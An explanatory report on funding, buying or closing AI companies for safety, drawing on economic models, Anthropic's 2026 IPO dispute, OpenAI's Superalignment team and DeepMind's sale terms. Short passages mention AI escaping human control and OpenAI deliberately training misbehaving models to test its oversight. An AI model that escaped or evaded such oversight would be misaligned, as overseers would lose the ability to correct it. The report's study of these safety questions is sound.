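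If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, the case for investing to gain influence is also weaker, because founders who can easily replace an investor's money have little financial reason to listen to that investor. If the money is hard to replace, the investor has more influence but also speeds the company up. An investor can avoid this tradeoff by offering something besides money, such as good advice, or by giving the profits to safety research that the displaced investors would not have funded.

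### Voting or selling

Economists have studied similar choices, mostly about pollution. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares investors who sell their shares in a harmful company (exit) with investors who keep them and vote for change (voice). In its model, a company can pay a cost *d* to avoid doing harm *h*, which benefits society whenever *h* is larger than *d*. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight *λ*, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who values it as much as their own.

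A person who owns the whole company bears the whole cost, and so will pay only if *λh* is larger than *d*. A shareholder with a fraction 1/*n* of the company bears only *d*/*n*, and votes for the change if

*λ* × [*h* − (1 − 1/*n*) × *d*] > *d*/*n*

As *n* grows, the shareholder's own loss shrinks towards zero. As long as *λ* is above zero, the condition then becomes *h* > *d*. A majority of small shareholders who care even slightly about other people will therefore vote for what is best for society.

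Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to prevent pollution that did $350 million of harm, but chose to pollute. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so prevention would have cost them $3.8 million. An investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 today would have lost about 19 cents.

Selling works less well in the model. It lowers the price of a harmful company's shares, which gives managers a reason to change, but selfish investors buy the cheaper shares and undo much of the effect. If even the most caring investors have a *λ* below three-quarters of *d*/*h*, nobody sells and no company changes.

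The model also explains why well-meaning buyers seldom take over harmful companies. Someone who bought DuPont to stop the pollution would have paid the price of a polluting company and then lost the full $19 million. The purchase would have been worthwhile only to someone who valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about five cents. Small shareholders could have stopped the pollution by voting, at almost no cost to each.

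These results favour using shareholder votes over buying shares alone, but they assume that shareholders are diversified, that their vote binds the company and that everyone knows how large the harm is. A founder who holds most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can block the strategy, as Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge. Investors also disagree widely about how much harm AI might do.

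The model differs from the AI industry in two other ways. Companies in the model raise no new money when investors sell, whereas AI companies raise money constantly, so refusing to fund them could have more effect than the model implies. In the model, a company that cleans up also keeps making the same amount of the same product, but an AI developer that pauses has less to sell and can lose customers and staff to a rival.

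Broccardo and colleagues treat a boycott by workers much like one by consumers, but think it is more likely to succeed when a company depends on highly qualified people who are hard to replace. AI developers depend on such people, which supports the objection about approval. If safety-minded researchers might otherwise have refused to work on frontier models, an investor who makes one developer look acceptable could weaken the boycott of all developers.

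The model also lends some support to the argument about profit. In it, a founder without personal wealth who promises to put social goals ahead of profit can't raise enough to cover the cost of starting up. A company that has already paid this cost can afford to give social goals more weight. But frontier developers face something like a new start-up cost with each generation of models, so they may have this freedom only while their existing models earn a great deal.

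### Paying a company to be careful

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) analyzes when a socially responsible fund can change a company that could get all its money from investors who care only about profit. The company chooses between a "dirty" method and a "clean" one, which does less harm but earns less. A fund that looks only at the harm done by companies it owns will buy companies that would have been clean anyway, so it makes a normal return without changing what any company does.

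To have an effect, the fund must compare what a company would do with and without its money, and it must accept a financial loss. Suppose a founder who cares only about profit would make $50 million with a careless method and $30 million with a safer one at the same scale. The fund has to make up the $20 million difference, for instance by paying $60 million for shares worth $40 million. In return it gets a contract that requires the safer method, or voting shares that let it choose the method. Other investors buy non-voting shares at a fair price. FTX, by contrast, bought non-voting shares in Anthropic.

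When money is short, Oehmke and Opp rank companies by how much good each dollar does. In the simplest case, where the founder cares only about profit, the fund counts all the harm and takes no share of the company's earnings, the score is

(harm avoided − profit given up) ÷ profit given up

If the safer method in the example avoided $100 million of harm, the score would be (100 − 20) ÷ 20, or 4. A company that would have been careful anyway scores zero. The best founders to fund are those who care about safety but, without help, would give in to commercial pressure. If Anthropic's founders would have been just as careful with venture capital, as Tallinn's reply seems to imply, then by this measure his money bought no extra caution.

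Oehmke and Opp assume that investors can observe the company's method and write it into a contract. A funder could write a factory's filters into a contract, but "develop AI safely" is much harder to define, and a developer chooses between safe and careless methods again with every model. Control gained in the first funding round may be worth little by the fifth. Researchers who dislike the funder's conditions can also leave and use the careless method elsewhere.

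In the model, a fund often does the most good by helping a clean company grow, because clean companies can't raise as much money as dirty ones. Many critics of AI investment would reject this because they think a larger, better-funded frontier developer is part of the danger, even if it is more careful than its rivals. They would apply the model's advice only to work that does not advance capabilities, such as testing other companies' AI models.

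### Buying something to leave it unused

A buyer could go further and close a company down. The closest economic argument is in Harstad's *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012). If a group of countries burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Economists call this leakage, and most estimates of the increase in carbon emissions elsewhere are between 5% and 25% of the group's own reduction. If the group mines less instead, the price rises and others mine more.

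Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign deposits that are barely worth mining and leave them in the ground. Suppose coal sells for $50 a tonne and a deposit costs $48 a tonne to mine. Its owner earns only $2 a tonne and should sell the rights for slightly more. If burning the coal would do $20 of harm a tonne, the group gains much more than it pays. Once it has bought all the deposits that are close to unprofitable, a small rise in the coal price no longer gives foreign owners anything new to mine. The group can then reduce its own production without leakage.

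This works because a deposit is tangible, has a clear owner and stays where it is. It also requires a market in which the countries have made every deal that benefits both sides. *Buy coal?*, an earlier version, warns that isolated purchases may happen too often or too rarely for the general good.

Buying an AI company and closing it would be less effective than buying a coal deposit and leaving the coal in the ground. If the company had 100 researchers and 80 of them joined rivals, the industry would lose at most 20 researchers, and the rivals would also gain whatever the 80 had learned. Published ideas would stay in use, and a cloud provider could rent the processors the company had used to someone else. Unlike coal deposits, AI companies can also be created, so people could found new ones in the hope of selling them to the same buyer.

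The cheapest companies would also be the least useful to close. For example, a philanthropist who bought AI21 Labs in early 2026 to shut down its language-model business would have paid for something that was about to happen anyway.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the protections those levels required. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that this could have forced the company to pause while its competitors carried on. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) reports that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on risks, which never came. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

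The leakage argument, that rivals would quickly fill the gap left by a pause, also bears on whether Anthropic's founding sped up AI. If the argument is right, rivals might also have filled the gap had Anthropic never existed, so its founding may have made little difference to the speed of progress. If its founding did make rivals hurry, a pause might let them slow down. Anthropic can consistently defend both its existence and its refusal to pause on its own only if it accepts that it has little control over the pace. The case for Anthropic then depends on whether it makes AI safer in other ways. The comparison isn't exact, because a leading developer in 2026 affects its rivals more than a start-up did in 2021.

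On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using an image of safety to attract investors and staff while it weakened its commitments and lobbied for rules that served its interests, as ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports.

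Signers included Oliver Hart, a co-author of *Exit versus Voice*, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, signed too, so not every signer can have objected to Anthropic for speeding up AI. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged people to think twice before buying the shares, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Hart's model suggests such a campaign would do little to a company's share price, but he and his co-authors think exit campaigns attract more publicity than shareholder votes.

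Some of the charges have clear support. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to Mint, the company's filing for its share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, but a company can seek changes to a bill to help its business, to make the law work better, or both.

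Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its leaders had already answered part of the charge in September, after Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the two companies of putting the race ahead of safety. Days later, Amodei joined Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in calling for slower AI development, ABC Color reports. A joint slowdown would avoid the problem Anthropic sees in pausing alone, but the companies give up little by calling for one until they agree on binding terms.

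Officials have also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the company was using fear to obtain regulations that would favour it. Albergotti thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark are sincere, but even if they are, they could still speed up the AI development they fear.

Anthropic's safety record is mixed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, but not to Anthropic. They found that OpenAI had taken the lead in assessing risks, and they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for gradually abandoning bans on military uses. Anthropic has kept some limits, and in November it was still in a legal fight with the White House over restrictions on the Defense Department's use of its models, according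 to The National.

Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. The institute isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic either, since Tegmark signed the November statement and Tallinn, another co-founder, owns a large stake in Anthropic. A bigger limitation is that the grades compare companies' practices, and a company with the best practices could still speed up the whole industry.

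### Evidence that would help to settle it

Anthropic's defenders believe that it takes business from less careful companies and sets a better example for them. Its critics believe that it adds to the race to develop AI and makes that race look responsible.

| Question | Expected if Anthropic makes AI safer overall | Expected if Anthropic mainly speeds up AI |
|---|---|---|
| How do rivals react to a new Claude model? | Their budgets and release dates barely change | They spend more, release sooner or test less |
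| What would its customers have used instead? | Models from less careful companies | Less AI, or the same AI later |
| Which of its safety practices do rivals copy? | Costly ones, including limits on releases | Mainly those that improve products |
| What happens when caution is expensive? | It delays profitable models, and rivals don't fully fill the gap | It finds reasons to go ahead |
| What would its early staff have done otherwise? | Capabilities research at other companies | Safety research elsewhere, or work outside AI |

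Rivals' plans would be the most useful evidence on whether the money speeds up AI development, but companies keep them secret and usually reveal them only in lawsuits. Release dates alone are hard to interpret, since several companies may launch models in the same month because they bought similar processors at the same time.

Early staff would be easier to study. A researcher could ask Anthropic's first hundred or so employees what other jobs they were considering in 2021 and 2022, and whether the support of well-known safety advocates affected their choice. They may remember their motives too favorably, so job offers and emails from the time would be better evidence. If most had been about to join another frontier developer, Wei Dai's worry about endorsement would be much weaker. If many had been planning to do safety research at universities or non-profits, the investors' reputations may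 have sped up AI more than their money did.

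## Whether skilled staff and computing power can be bought

The case for buying a company assumes that safety research lacks people and infrastructure, and that an owner can supply them. In 2022, supporters could hope that buying a few start-ups would more than double the amount of alignment research. The field has grown considerably since then, and it now most lacks people and resources that buying a company may not provide.

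### What safety research is short of

By one estimate, about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, spread over 67 organisations. The estimate relies partly on staff pages and LinkedIn profiles and probably misses some people at large companies. If the field has kept growing at its long-run rate of about 21% a year, it had roughly 730 people in 2026. A buyer of AI21 might have gained 60 researchers, who would have added about 8% to that total.

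There are plenty of newcomers. Research fellowships, in which people spend a few months on a project under a mentor, will produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the work falls, so organisations look for recruits who need almost no supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. The interviews are based on impressions, but other recent hiring surveys report a similar shortage and also find that research managers and heads of operations are hard to recruit.

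An established AI company employs experienced managers, and a good research manager need not be a great researcher. These managers may be the most useful people a buyer could get. But most of the staff would be engineers new to safety research, who would need supervision from senior safety researchers, and the field already has too few of those. If one senior researcher can supervise six engineers (an invented figure), 60 engineers would need ten.

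Computing power is easier to buy than skilled staff, and a buyer can get it without acquiring a company. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most resources together probably used less than half. SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A start-up's own infrastructure is therefore mainly its software for training and testing models, and the staff who know how to use it.

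Access to the strongest models is much harder to get. Engineers who build safety measures into a commercial model have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, getting facts right or following instructions. MATS Research concludes that nobody can study this work outside a frontier developer. Someone who bought AI21 or Cohere could examine everything about that company's models but would learn nothing about Claude's internals. To examine those, the buyer would have to buy Anthropic, which was worth more than $1 trillion in November 2026.

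### What happens to staff after a sale

In *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar at the Wharton School, used US census records to study how long workers stay after a larger company buys their start-up. The study covers 3,700 high-tech start-ups, all less than ten years old, that were bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the same year, and he also matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender. He left out founders and the first employees, who might have had a say in the sale, and anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters.

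By the following year, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their new employer. He gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of someone at an online fashion start-up who learns that Walmart is buying the company. To test the idea, he calculated the share of each company's former employees who had moved to start-ups, and counted a mismatch when this share was higher at a worker's old company than at the buyer. Acquired workers with a mismatch were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year than those without one. Among ordinary hires, a mismatch made almost no difference, which fits Kim's explanation because they had known what they were joining.

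Another possible explanation is that buyers wanted the technology and dismissed the people. Kim found no meaningful difference in departures between start-ups with patents and those without, which is evidence against that explanation. But his records do not show whether people resigned or were dismissed, or whether they were engineers or sales staff. The records also end long before the current competition for AI researchers began.

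Given these results, the earlier assumption that 60% of AI21's staff would stay seems reasonable for the first year, though more would leave after that. Kim excluded the roughly 10% of acquired workers who spent less than two quarters with the buyer. Of 100 people at a start-up, about 90 would stay at least two quarters, and 66% of those, or 59, would still be there a year later.

The people a buyer most wants may be the hardest to keep. The best-paid quarter of staff are normally less likely than others to leave, but after an acquisition they left at a disproportionately high rate, starting in the second year. Kim suspects that they stayed until they received the first part of their shares. Among companies that bought several start-ups, departures averaged about 60% and were 0.9 percentage points lower for each earlier purchase. A philanthropist would usually be buying for the first time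 and so would lack this small benefit of experience.

Kim's published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, finds a smaller gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires when staff had worked at the start-up for a long time, when its founders stayed, or when the buyer kept it as a separate organisation. A foundation with no AI business of its own could easily keep the company separate. Keeping the founders would be harder if the foundation had to replace the top management to change the mission, as the 2022 proposal expected it might.

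*The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) does not study changes of mission. Its departure rates are probably too low for a purchase of this kind, because an engineer who joined to build products and must now do safety research faces a bigger change than a new owner, although some engineers would welcome it. Departures could also add to capabilities research. Kim reports that many people who leave start new ventures, some of which compete directly with the buyer. After the purchase of an AI company, the safety-motivated buyer's own money might help fund these ventures.

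### Hiring the team and leaving the company

In some acquihires, such as Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, the buyer hires the staff without buying the company. Globes lists Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI and Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq as other examples.

A safety-motivated buyer could copy this. It would make offers only to the people it wanted, without taking over customers or a sales department, and each person could refuse. If Kim is right that choice keeps people in their jobs, those who accepted should be more likely to stay with the buyer than acquired workers are. They might still be less likely to stay than ordinary hires, since remaining at the old company is unattractive once its leaders have gone. Kim's data are too old to show whether this happens.

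The approach has two drawbacks for safety. The company left behind can hire new engineers and carry on, as Inflection did, so the deal may do little to reduce capabilities research. Employees can also refuse the offer if they prefer another. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia could offer high pay and jobs in some of the largest AI businesses in the world, whereas a non-profit would have to attract people mainly with the work itself. If it can do that, it can probably recruit them without a deal with their employer.

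### What a retention package secures

According to Kim, buyers of start-ups commonly offer employees shares that vest (become theirs) over three to four years. Typically nothing vests in the first year. Contracts often also forbid employees from joining a competitor, but California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not enforce such terms.

Suppose an engineer is due $4 million of shares in four equal yearly instalments. Leaving after 11 months would cost the engineer all $4 million, and leaving after 13 months would cost $3 million. Such a package makes leaving expensive for a time and many departure dates predictable, although a rival that badly wants the engineer can cover the loss. It can't make anyone interested in safety research or good at it, and some people will stay only for the shares. Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion for Hugging Face's staff, but it wants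 them to continue with roughly the work they already do.

A philanthropic buyer would also find it harder to keep staff by offering shares, because people stay for shares only if they expect them to be valuable, and a company that gives up commercial work for safety research will usually be worth less. The buyer would probably have to promise cash instead. At $1 million a year each (another invented figure), keeping AI21's 200 staff for four years would have cost $800 million on top of the purchase price.

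A buyer who keeps most of a team may also keep a smaller share of its value than of its members. Kim cites studies in which the loss of one member of a founding team or a group of inventors led to a large, lasting fall in the performance of the others. These studies are a good argument for buying a whole team, as is the difficulty of judging from outside which members do the best work.

### Turning engineers into safety researchers

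OpenAI believed in 2023 that people new to alignment could do it well. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the company's new alignment team, describes alignment as fundamentally a machine learning problem and urges successful machine learning researchers to switch to it. The team took in staff from other parts of the company.

Many of a language-model engineer's skills carry over to safety research. An engineer who can navigate a large codebase, keep a training run going and measure small changes in a model's behaviour can do much of the work in a safety experiment. MATS Research found that frontier developers mainly use their own engineers to fill the jobs that put safety measures into products. Security specialists may need even less retraining. In a recent analysis of one job board for people who want to do good with their careers, nearly half the posts at AI developers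 called for information security skills.

Engineers are less likely to have what MATS Research's interviewees call "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. They may also need to learn which dangers from AI are plausible and which research would address them. People can learn both, but mostly from senior researchers, who are in short supply.

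Programmes that train people for safety research report good results. MATS says that about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. But they already wanted to do this work and had passed a very selective admissions process. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, also warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a new owner told 200 employees to switch to safety research. Even with volunteers, some of the employers MATS Research interviewed thought a three-month project was too short to show who could work independently.

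Some employees may not accept the case for working on AI safety. Advocates have proposed using one-to-one conversations to persuade capabilities researchers to switch to safety research. A critic replied that several prominent AI researchers had spent dozens of hours or more on the arguments about AI risk and remained unconvinced. An owner can still give a sceptic well-defined work, such as building a test for dangerous capabilities, but shouldn't expect much initiative.

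The same critic questioned how much it helps safety when someone leaves capabilities research. Suppose progress in each field depends on the percentage change in its size, so that every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. Moving 60 people from a capabilities field of 30,000 to a safety field of 600 would shrink the first by only 0.2% and enlarge the second by 10%. Nearly all the benefit would then come from the safety research they do, so a buyer should choose people for their promise as safety researchers. A supporter of the plan thought that fewer than 1,000 people at a few companies and universities were behind most general progress in AI. Moving 60 people out of that group would shrink it by at least 6%, which would matter a great deal, but few of them are likely to work at a start-up that a philanthropist could afford.

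### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

The team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, who said that it received far less than 20% through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When researchers asked for extra processors between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.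 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

OpenAI had also never explained how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Even on the most generous reading, the promise would have shrunk relative to the company, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would buy later. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Tripling is plausible, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

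Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over processors. But one source said the team had had trouble from the start.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 remaining members other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company would focus on rigorously testing the models it was developing. By late August, co-founder John Schulman had also left, as had Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and several other safety researchers, according to Fortune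 (2024).

OpenAI already had the processors, the researchers and a public commitment, so a lack of infrastructure can't explain the failure. Managers had to divide scarce computing power every quarter, and products took priority. The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI had the legal power to make managers keep the promise, but since it named no amount for any quarter, directors would have struggled to show that managers had broken it.

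A safety-motivated owner could avoid some of these mistakes. It could define the share as a percentage of all the computing power the company uses each quarter, have someone outside management check the figures, and let the head of safety research appeal to the board. But each quarter, an owner who needs revenue from products would face the same choice as OpenAI's managers did.

### When AI systems do more of the research

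Some teams at frontier developers told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They are moving towards AI agents that write entire software features by themselves. Experienced engineers get much more out of these agents than junior engineers do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, but they would still want people with good judgment about what to study.

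The skills a buyer would acquire may be less needed by the time the team is ready, which weakens the argument for buying one. Employers interviewed by MATS Research most wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research programme, and a language-model company has many such people. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A buyer who agreed a deal at the end of 2026, completed it in 2027 and spent another year retraining the staff might get a skilled team just as AI agents became able to do much of its work.

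A simple model shows how the bottleneck moves. Let *S* be the number of senior researchers and *c* the number of projects each can direct in a year. Let *E* be the number of engineers and *r* the number of projects each can carry out. Then

projects finished in a year = the smaller of *S* × *c* and *E* × *r*

In an invented example, ten senior researchers can each direct four projects, and 60 engineers can each complete half a project. The engineers limit the total to 30 projects, so hiring 20 more would raise it to 40. If AI agents then made each engineer three times as productive, the original 60 could complete 90 projects, but the senior researchers could still direct only 40, so hiring more engineers would add nothing. Agents may also help senior researchers supervise more projects. Even so, a buyer needs to know which group limits the number of projects, and the interviews suggest that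 it is increasingly the senior researchers.

If AI systems can do research, computing power becomes more valuable because it can run these systems as well as experiments. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it. Some advisers to philanthropists now suggest paying for AI labour directly, especially if AI progress becomes extremely fast. Unlike a company's staff, an AI system doesn't need a retention package, and a funder can stop paying for it at any time.

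The main difficulty with using AI labour for safety research is checking its work. OpenAI expected that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It proposed using other AI systems to help, and deliberately training some models to misbehave to see whether its tests would catch them. Until such methods are reliable, buying more AI labour may produce more results that nobody can trust. Developers also decide who may use their strongest models and at what price, and they may keep the best ones for their own staff. A safety-motivated investor could make guaranteed access for outside safety researchers a condition of investing, and that access might be worth more than a smaller company's team.

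### Other ways to spend the money

AI safety non-profits together spend about $1 billion a year, so the $2.5 billion that AI21 might have cost at the end of 2025 could have funded all of them for two and a half years. But money may soon be less scarce. Estimates of what donors could eventually give to AI safety, mostly from Anthropic shares, range from about $40 billion to $100 billion. The person who made the higher estimate thinks the best opportunities already have funding, and that doubling the present rate of giving would roughly halve the good done by each extra dollar. A very expensive purchase is easier to defend if the money would otherwise go unspent, though it still has to compete with other large projects.

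| Use of the money | What it adds | What could still hold the work back |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a company | A working team, managers and training software | Departures, and too few senior safety researchers |
| Hiring directly | People who chose safety research | A slow search for senior staff |
| Grants for computing power | Larger experiments by existing researchers | No access to closed models |
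| Paying for AI-run research | Large amounts of work that can start and stop quickly | Checking the results, and developers' control of access |
| Founding new companies | Teams with a safety mission from the start | Inexperience, and pressure from customers |

People hired directly are more likely to stay because they chose their employer, which acquired workers did not. At Kim's departure rates, a funder who wants 60 people in place a year later would need to hire about 68 directly or bring in about 91 through an acquisition. Employers can also test candidates before hiring them, whereas the buyer of a whole company has usually worked with none of its staff. Some employers told MATS Research that four-week work trials would let them assess four to five times as many people as longer placements do.

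Grants for computing power suit researchers who have good ideas but lack the computing power to test them. If Kahn's sources are right, this was true of OpenAI's Superalignment team, even though the company was one of the best equipped in the world. A funder who pays for a specific project's processors can make sure that the project gets them, which the team could not do. Work on the strongest models also needs the developer's permission.

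*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* agrees with supporters of acquisitions that teams who have finished projects together are valuable, but proposes building such teams by founding new companies. It expects most of these companies to fail and a few to do a great deal of good. It also accepts that companies with customers may prefer safety methods that work on current models but not on stronger ones. A purchased company that still needed revenue would have the same problem.

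A funder that still thinks an existing team is worth buying can test it on a safety project before making an offer. The funder could pay a company such as AI21 a few million dollars to have ten of its engineers work on the project under a senior researcher whom the funder supplies. The funder would learn how quickly the engineers picked up the subject, how much supervision they needed and whether they wanted to do more.

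## Whether a new mission lasts after the deal

A safety-motivated owner who keeps a good team can direct it to safety research, but the work continues only while the people in charge want it to. That can change when budgets run short, executives leave or the company is sold again. DeepMind is the longest-running test of whether safeguards survive such changes, because its founders negotiated them before selling the company to Google in 2014.

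### DeepMind's terms with Google

Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, set conditions for its sale to Google. According to *不得用於軍事用途、控制權被削弱…Google吞下顧慮收購DeepMind都因他*, a Chinese-language extract from Mallaby's book, DeepMind was to stay in London, run its own affairs and keep its own way of hiring. The founders also insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. To dilute Google's control of the technology, they wanted an ethics and safety review board with themselves and some prominent outsiders as members.

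These terms worried Harrison, a lawyer who advised Google on the $650 million purchase. He doubted that a company could sign a contract that kept it from doing its best for shareholders, and he feared that shareholders would sue. Google's leaders accepted the terms because they wanted Hassabis. Harrison said that in up to half of its deals, Google could accept the founder or chief executive leaving, but it saw Hassabis as the future of its AI strategy. The founders' bargaining power therefore depended heavily on Hassabis's value to Google, and it was probably greatest just before they signed.

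Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation, that the companies had a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people, if DeepMind ever created it. One source told Hodson that the board had solid legal backing, and another that all three founders sat on it. But neither company had named the members, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. As Hodson describes it, the board's power applied only to AGI, so it did little to protect whatever DeepMind built before AGI.

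An early example is DeepMind's health division, which under Suleyman developed software to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later it announced that DeepMind's would become part of it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said no hospital's contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

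Suleyman had also appointed a panel of respected outsiders to review the health work. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. People familiar with the dispute told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought it provided more radical oversight than Bracken had expected, because members were free to speak publicly. Google still took over the division.

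Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to leave Google altogether. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. But DeepMind lost £282 million (about $360 million) in 2017, even after billing £54 million to other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted less than three years.

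Google ended its talks with DeepMind about autonomy in April 2021. DeepMind's founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Instead, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. DeepMind told The Verge that it still had "operational autonomy".

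The ban on military use did not last either. Google adopted a similar company-wide rule after its staff protested against a Pentagon project in 2018, but dropped it in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. In 2026 it signed an AI contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the contract, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request, according to Fortune (2026).

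In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Later that month, news broke that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

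DeepMind's 2014 terms secured money, a base in London and several years of freedom in daily work, but not lasting control over how Google uses the technology. One likely weakness is that the only known parties to the contract were Google and DeepMind. After the sale, Google owned the company that would have had to enforce the contract against it.

DeepMind's safety research has lasted better than its founders' control. Google DeepMind (2025) describes extensive work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and a training method meant to keep an AI system's long-term plans understandable to people. Shane Legg, the third founder, leads an internal council on AGI safety. But Google has commercial reasons to want models it can understand and control, so this research's survival is weak evidence that the deal's terms protected it.

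### Aleph Alpha's change of course

The Schwarz Group gained influence over Aleph Alpha without buying the whole company. It held about 20% and had joined a 2023 funding round of more than $500 million, part of which was research, business and licensing commitments instead of payments for shares. In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever larger language models. It turned to PhariaAI, a platform on which customers could also run other companies' models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

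Meanwhile, Schwarz was gaining more say over strategy and appointments. In August 2025 a former head of Lidl's online business joined Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, as co-chief executive. By October Andrulis had lost the post and been offered a seat on the advisory board. Early in 2026 the company cut about 50 jobs, and Andrulis said he had left for good. A Swiss newspaper reported that the company had pushed him out. He declined to comment on Schwarz's influence.

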